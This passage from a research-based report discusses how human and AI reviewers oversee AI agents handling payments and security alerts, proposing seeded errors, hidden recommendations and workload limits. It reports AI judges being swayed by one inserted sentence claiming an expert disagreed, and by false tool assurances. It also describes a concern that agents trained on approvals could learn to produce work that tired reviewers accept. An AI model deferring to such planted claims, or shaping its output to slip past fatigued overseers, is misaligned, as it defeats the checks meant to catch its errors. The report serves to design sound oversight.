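Changing the type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of AI judge made correlated errors, and that using the two in sequence brought only small gains. Its evidence came from grading written work against set criteria, so the findings may not apply to invoices or security logs.

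### AI reviewers defer too

An AI reviewer can also accept another system's conclusion even when it has the evidence to reject it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges that could inspect an agent's finished work, for example by searching a database or running code. They recorded each judge's verdict, then repeated the test with one added sentence claiming that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict.

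This sentence caused a judge to reverse up to 40% of its correct verdicts, depending on the model and the task. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, then failed the agent's work anyway. The two Claude models in the test reached the right conclusion and then overrode it in 67% to 75% of their harmful changes. They also changed their verdicts more often in the cases they investigated longest.

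A one-line instruction telling the judge not to rely on earlier reviews cut the harmful changes from 18% to 5% for one model. But it also reduced how often the note corrected a mistaken judge, from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it might work less well against an unexpected one.

AI reviewers may also trust the output of software tools. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to look for security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from an automatic code analyser. Some notes falsely stated that a necessary safety check was present, and others falsely stated that one was missing. Compared with true notes about the same code, the false assurances reduced the share of real flaws that models found by up to 19 percentage points. The false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models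 often looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

In contrast, Brown and colleagues found that their judges were usually easier to persuade to fail good work than to pass bad work. Their note only gave a verdict, while a false alarm about a specific line of code gives the model something to look for, which may explain the difference. A company shouldn't assume that an AI reviewer will err on the side of caution.

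Liu and Gao had some success checking the notes separately. They asked each model to compare every claim with the code, showed it which claims were false, and then had it judge the code as a whole. With these checks, one model that had received false assurances found 12 percentage points more of the flaws. A second model improved about half as much, which could have been chance. The payment agent's line "supplier details verified" is the same kind of assurance, so an AI reviewer should either check it against the supplier records before using it or not be shown it.

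Fixed rules avoid this problem because confident wording doesn't change their results. A rule can compare two account numbers, reject a duplicate invoice or enforce a spending limit the same way every time. But it covers only the problems someone anticipated, and it will accept a forged account number that an agent has already copied into the supplier records.

### Letting an automated check choose the cases

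An automated check can select the cases that a person should review and leave the final decision to them. This saves the reviewer time, and errors are more common in the selected cases than in the full set. Suppose a check flags 90% of wrong payments and 5% of sound ones, and the agent is wrong 1% of the time. The reviewer then sees about 6% of all payments, and roughly 15% of those are wrong.

If the clerk catches 80% of the errors in this smaller queue, the other figures stay the same, and the check costs almost nothing to run, the system saves money when the loss from an error is above about $54. Automatically blocking every flagged payment would save money only above $550, because it would stop many sound payments. Having the clerk read every payment would save money only above $873.

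The saving lets more errors through, because nobody reads the wrong payments that the check misses. Together, the check and the clerk catch 72% of wrong payments, compared with 80% if the clerk reads everything equally well. For losses above about $8,200, catching the extra 8 percentage points is worth more than the clerk's time, so the company should send every payment of that size to a person. The $8,200 threshold would be higher if the clerk became less attentive during long runs of sound payments. It would be lower if the check and the clerk tended to miss different errors in the smaller queue than in the full one.

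## How to design the reviewer's task

An automated check can select which payments a clerk reads, but the clerk still has to notice what is wrong with them. Researchers have tested several ways to help, but most reduce only one kind of error, so a company needs to know which error it wants to prevent before it changes the reviewer's screen, training or hours.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

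Cognitive forcing targets commission errors, which people often make when the system's answer replaces their own judgement. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested it on 199 people recruited online. Participants picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from photographs of meals and chose a healthier substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

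One set of displays showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, people either made their own choice first and could then change it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it. Another group had no AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
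| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter, and the three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. When the AI was wrong, people who used these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing did not raise overall accuracy, and every group did worse than the AI alone.

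Overall accuracy stayed the same, apparently because forcing made people reject some good advice. A rough calculation from the reported averages suggests that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary displays and 67% with forcing, though the difference may be due to chance. If a clerk's decisions shifted by the same amounts with a payment agent that is wrong 2% of the time, the clerk would make about 13 more mistakes on sound payments for each extra error caught. That can still be worthwhile if a missed fraud costs far more than a delayed payment.

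People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary displays (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but those differences could be due to chance.

The effects depended on how much people enjoy demanding thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. Among the half with higher scores, the forcing designs reduced the share of wrong suggestions people followed from 77% to 57%. Among the other half, the share fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The high scorers also trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones. If a manager removes such a design because of complaints, those complaints may have come from the people it helps most.

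Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only where it is likely to improve decisions. For example, a clerk might have to record an answer before seeing the agent's recommendation when a supplier's bank account has changed, but not for every stationery order. Participants in their experiment spent about 15 minutes on a low-stakes task, so the experiment cannot show whether a clerk would still record a genuine judgement after six months or click the first option.

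### Practice with a system that fails

Being warned that a system can fail has less effect than seeing it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 2008) trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected.

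In the test that followed, the aid missed two of 14 faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last one. When it first missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only received a warning missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had practised with failures. The second time, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned students had apparently learned from the first miss what the others had learned in practice, but in real work such a miss could cost a company a great deal.

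Practice with missed faults did not reduce commission errors. Almost three-quarters of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with no difference between the groups. Most of them had not looked at every reading that would have shown it was wrong, but one in five had looked at them all and followed it anyway.

In an experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, students who encountered wrong diagnoses from an automated aid in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look more closely for faults when the aid gave no alert. People seem to lose trust in the particular function that failed. An analyst who has practised only with an agent's bad recommendations may therefore be no better at finding attacks among the alerts the agent closed.

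Teaching people about automation bias has a similarly narrow effect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that it reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which fits these experiments, where training reduced some errors but did not eliminate them.

It is unclear how long the benefit of practising with failures lasts. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that failures affect people's behaviour more strongly than periods when the aid works well. However, the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gave weak evidence that a single success can undo the caution that follows a failure. A company should therefore repeat the practice and include each kind of failure it wants reviewers to catch.

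Some companies add warnings but not training. Kahn and colleagues describe how Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 because its driver-assistance controls might not prevent misuse. A software update made the warnings more prominent and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers received a written summary, which they could ignore, but no training or test. Four months later, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into the update. Kahn and colleagues recommend setting standards for what users must understand. A company could apply this by having clerks find errors in practice invoices before they approve real ones.

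### A second person

A second reviewer will not necessarily catch what the first one misses. In the crew experiments by Skitka and colleagues, pairs of students did no better than students who worked alone. A parallel study found that automation bias persisted in crews of professional pilots.

People who work in pairs may leave the checking to each other. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments in which people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Pairs checked the system less than people working alone when they expected the researchers to evaluate only the team's performance, but not when they expected individual feedback.

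This fits the accountability experiments and suggests how to arrange a second review. The two clerks should work from different evidence, and each should record a decision without seeing the other's. Each should later learn which errors they personally missed.

### The source record beside the agent's claim

Reviewers skip checks that take too long. Putting the original record next to the agent's claim makes the check quicker and can reveal errors that reviewers can't see in the agent's summary. The maze experiments and the test of fuller approval prompts by Hossain and colleagues are fairly good evidence for this.

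The system that selects the evidence can also direct attention to the wrong place. In an experiment with 112 professional airport screeners, software marked suspicious objects in X-ray images of bags. Screeners missed more knives when the software sometimes marked a harmless object while the weapon was elsewhere. A payment agent that highlights the matching total on an invoice could similarly distract the clerk from the account number.

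A separate program should fetch the record from a source the agent cannot edit. For a payment, this could be the account number on the company's last three bank transfers to the supplier. A security analyst needs the original log for the whole period in question and a clear statement of whether the search worked.

### Breaks, rotation and unaided practice

Breaks address the decline in attention during long periods of watching. European aviation rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing. In 2016, Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez examined screening records from an international airport and found that detection declined even within these short sessions when bags arrived quickly. The right session length therefore depends on the pace of the work.

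Briefly returning a task to people can restore some of their attention to it. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had people supervise an automated engine monitor in a flight simulator. Those who took over the monitoring for ten minutes partway through caught more of the automation's failures after it resumed than those who never did.

Unaided practice also protects skills that reviewers would otherwise lose. In a 2009 study of airline pilots, Matt Ebbatson found that their manual flying depended more on how much they had flown by hand in recent weeks than on their total experience. Another study found that pilots overrated their manual skills relative to their performance in a simulator. A company should therefore test its reviewers' skills, since they may not notice a decline.

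None of these studies involved AI agents, and reading invoices differs from flying a plane. But the remedy is worth trying because it takes little time. Matching invoices without the agent for an hour a week would take up 2.5% of a clerk's 40-hour week. The company could also compare the clerk's decisions, which the agent had not influenced, with the agent's own.

### Planting errors, as airports do

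A seeded error is a known mistake that a company places in the review queue to see whether reviewers catch it. Airports have used the idea for years under the name threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener stops the bag, the software displays a message that the threat was artificial, and the screener examines the real contents again. If the screener lets the bag through, the software reports the miss.

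Real bombs are so rare that an airport can learn how many its screeners miss only by planting fake ones. Anthropic used the same method when it planted a dangerous command among the approval prompts for its coding agent.

Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger examined in 2005 whether airports can use these results to judge individual screeners. They concluded that an airport needs to combine results over a long period and use a large, representative library of threats. It also has to allow for differences in difficulty, since a knife seen edge-on in a full suitcase is much harder to spot than a pistol lying flat in an empty one. Otherwise, a screener who happened to get easier images would look more careful.

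Seeded errors might also improve detection by making errors less rare. Jeremy Wolfe's group reported in 2007 that most of its attempts to stop people missing rare targets had failed. The one that worked gave people short practice periods in which targets were common and they learned after each picture whether they had been right. They then found more of the targets when targets were rare again and the feedback had stopped.

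One planted error a day may not have the same effect, because targets were common in Wolfe's practice periods. If a clerk reads 30 payments a day and one is a plant, planted errors make up only about 3% of the queue. A ten-minute drill in which half the invoices are wrong, with immediate feedback, would be closer to what his group tested.

Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a clerk catches 16 of 20 seeded errors, or 80%. The 95% confidence interval for the clerk's detection rate runs from roughly 58% to 92%. A colleague who catches 12 of 20 may be just as good, because chance could easily produce a gap of that size. If five clerks together catch 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%. A company can therefore estimate its team's detection rate long before it has enough data to rank individual clerks.

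Planted errors must resemble the mistakes that matter. If every planted invoice has the wrong total, clerks will learn to check totals and may check bank accounts less carefully. The software must block a planted payment even if the clerk approves it. Staff should know that the company plants errors, but not which cases contain them.

### Measuring reviewers fairly

Three measures are more informative than the approval rate, but each can mislead:

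| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate on seeded errors | Whether reviewers catch known mistakes | Easy or familiar plants make it too high, and small samples make it unreliable |
| False rejection rate | How much sound work reviewers block | A clerk who approves everything scores a perfect zero |
| Review time compared with complexity | Whether difficult cases get more attention | Experienced people are quicker, and an open screen does not prove that anyone is reading it |

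The detection rate and the false rejection rate should be read together, because a clerk can raise the first by rejecting more payments and lower the second by approving more. The clerk has become better at telling good payments from bad ones only if one rate improves and the other doesn't get worse.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how often reviewers disagree with the agent. A falling rate could mean that reviewers have stopped thinking, or that the agent has improved. Seeded errors can help separate these explanations, because a better agent does not make them harder to catch, except by making real errors rarer.

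Activity, such as the number of messages a reviewer sends to an agent, is an even weaker sign of care. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one regular user of AI said that a long exchange could still be mindless if it consisted mainly of replies such as "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this".

Tracking reviewers in these ways is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. A company might collect review times to find out whether its clerks are overloaded, then use the same data to decide who gets a bonus. They also warn of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to aim for it. Clerks who know that fast approvals look bad can leave each invoice open for an extra minute while they do something else.

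A company can reduce these risks by agreeing with staff beforehand on what data it will collect and how long it will keep it. It could report results to managers for the whole team and show individual results only to the reviewer they describe. When a result is poor, the company should first look at the workload and the evidence on the screen, since those may explain it. This approach makes it harder to identify a reviewer who approves everything without looking, so the company could allow an exception when someone misses far more errors over several months than chance would explain.

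### The 2026 inventory of remedies

In an August 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues sorted proposals from research on automation, psychology and computer interfaces into six categories. The last column below shows whether any of the studies of agents by Anthropic, Banstola, Dissanayake, Grunde-McLaughlin, Hossain, Tang, Zhou and their colleagues tested each proposal. "No" means that none of these studies did, although other researchers may have.

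| Category | Proposals | Tested on people overseeing agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording one's own view first; choosing whether to see the AI's output; answering a question about one's reasons; verifying a consequential step before it goes ahead | Verification: partly, through approval prompts and checkpoints. Others: no |
| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do without approval; review in batches; automatic checks before human review; interfaces that direct attention | Interfaces: yes, with mixed results. Others: no |
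| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times, disagreement and requests for evidence; seeded errors; comparing the agent's style with signs of fatigue; audits; software that watches for lapses | Seeded errors: yes, as a measure. Review times: partly. Others: no |
| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI; lessons in evaluating AI output; lessons in noticing one's own lapses | No |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforced breaks; rotation between tasks; shifts that share long or risky work | No |
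| Role design | Choosing reviewers with the right expertise; keeping reviewers separate from people who benefit from approval; removing targets that reward speed | Expertise: partly, since skilled programmers caught more defects. Others: no |

Several of the untested proposals have support from other fields. For example, Buçinca's experiment tested having people record their own view before seeing the AI's advice, but they were choosing food, not supervising an agent that could act.

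Mitchell and colleagues propose two forms of monitoring, which they describe as new. One tracks whether reviewers ask for more information when more is at stake, on the grounds that a reviewer who stops asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. The other checks whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire, because Mitchell and colleagues fear that agents trained on people's approvals could learn to produce work that tired people accept. Both ideas are plausible, but researchers still need to show that these signals predict missed errors.

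They also argue that breaks, rotation, seeded errors and audits still work as a reviewer's judgement deteriorates, because none of these measures depends on the reviewer noticing the deterioration. This is a good reason to schedule breaks instead of relying on people to take them. But a seeded error only reveals that a reviewer has missed something. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a miss could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, and the benefit depends on whether that response works.

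### An illustrative procedure for payments

The following procedure is an illustration based on the evidence, but no experiment has tested it as a whole. It assumes that an agent prepares 200 payments a day and that a clerk has three hours to review them. A company would have to replace these figures with its own.

1. **Selection.** Fixed rules send about 30 payments a day to the clerk. These include every payment to a new or changed account, every payment above $5,000, every case in which a record search failed or the documents disagree, and five others chosen at random. One of the 30 is a seeded error. The remaining payments go out within a daily limit.
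2. **First view.** The clerk sees the invoice and purchase order, with the account number on the invoice next to the one on the company's last bank transfers to that supplier. A separate program fetches the bank record. The agent's recommendation stays hidden.
3. **Record.** The clerk notes whether the account numbers match, which record confirms this, and whether to pay or hold. The agent's recommendation then appears. If the clerk changes the decision after seeing it, the software keeps both versions.
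4. **Workload.** The clerk handles 15 cases in the morning and 15 in the afternoon, at an average of six minutes each, with a short break halfway through each session. Extra cases go to another clerk or wait until the next day.
5. **Doubt.** The clerk can hold a payment with one click and does not have to write a justification. A colleague who prepared neither the payment nor the supplier's record phones the supplier on a number from the original contract. If the account details have changed, that colleague must also approve the payment.
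6. **Measurement.** Each month the company calculates the team's detection rate on seeded errors, the share of sound payments it held, and the time it spent on simple and complicated cases. Clerks see their own missed errors on the same day.

Holding a payment takes no more effort than approving it, which avoids the incentive Beck and colleagues found for reviewers to accept errors. The record of the clerk's first decisions also shows how often the clerk defers to the agent.

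The $5,000 limit is based on the earlier net-benefit example and assumes that the clerk catches 80% of errors. If the clerk catches a much lower share of the seeded errors, the company will have to improve the review or send the clerk fewer routine payments.

One seeded error a day gives a single clerk about 20 a month. If the clerk catches 16, the company cannot be confident that the clerk's true catch rate is above 60%, so it should wait for more results before it relaxes any other control.

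### An illustrative procedure for alerts

An alert agent needs a different procedure because its most dangerous mistakes are the alerts it wrongly closes without anyone seeing them. This example is also based on the evidence but untested. It assumes that the agent closes 600 alerts a day and that one analyst has five hours to check those closures, while colleagues handle the alerts it escalates.

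| Part of the procedure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Selection | The analyst receives 60 cases. Software picks 35 closed alerts with a warning sign, such as a search that returned nothing, a missing log or an account with wide access. It picks another 15 closed alerts at random and adds ten escalated alerts that colleagues are already handling. |
| First view | The analyst sees the original alert and can search the full logs. The agent's verdict and summary stay hidden. |
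| Record | The analyst writes down a verdict, the logs and period searched, and the fact that best supports the verdict. The agent's trace then appears, and the analyst notes any search that failed or covered too little. |
| Workload | The analyst checks 12 cases an hour in five separate sessions, with other work in between. Once a fortnight, the analyst spends an afternoon on new alerts without the agent. |
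| Doubt | The analyst reopens the alert. A colleague investigates it from the logs without seeing the first opinion. If an attack could spread in the meantime, the analyst can lock the account or disconnect the computer at once. |
| Measurement | Security staff plant five known attacks a week among the alerts the agent has closed. The company tracks how many the team finds, how many harmless alerts it reopens, and whether harder cases take longer. |

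The queue includes escalated alerts to keep the agent's verdict hidden from the analyst. If it contained only alerts the agent had closed, the analyst would know that the agent had judged all of them harmless. Including escalated alerts also makes real attacks less rare in the queue.

The staff plant the attacks among all 600 closed alerts, not just the analyst's 60, so that the test includes omission errors. Suppose they plant 20 in a month, the software selects 12 for review, and the analyst recognises nine. The analyst caught 75% of the attacks in the queue, but the whole procedure caught only 45% of those planted. In this case the company would gain more from improving the selection than from retraining the analyst.

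How much doubt should lead an analyst to reopen an alert depends on the costs. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, recommend escalating an alert when the chance of an attack is at least:

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the ratio assumed in the study, the threshold is about 9%. If it costs 1,000 times as much, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. The study reported large savings from this approach, but it simulated the decisions with a standard set of network data and did not test any analysts.

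They also add a safety rule that escalates alerts when the model is highly uncertain, which they define as a probability between 45% and 55%. With a threshold of 9%, that rule changes nothing, because the system would escalate all of those alerts anyway. Uncertainty from missing evidence is more worrying, because the model may still be confident that an alert is harmless.

People cannot reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.3% chance, so the analyst needs a simpler rule. One option is to reopen an alert whenever the record that would rule out an attack is missing or incomplete. For an unexpected login from Singapore, that record might be the list of internet addresses the company uses to route its staff's traffic. If the list is out of date, the analyst would reopen the alert even if the agent's explanation sounds convincing. If logs are often missing, this rule could reopen too many alerts,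 and the company would have to repair its logging before relying on the agent to close them.
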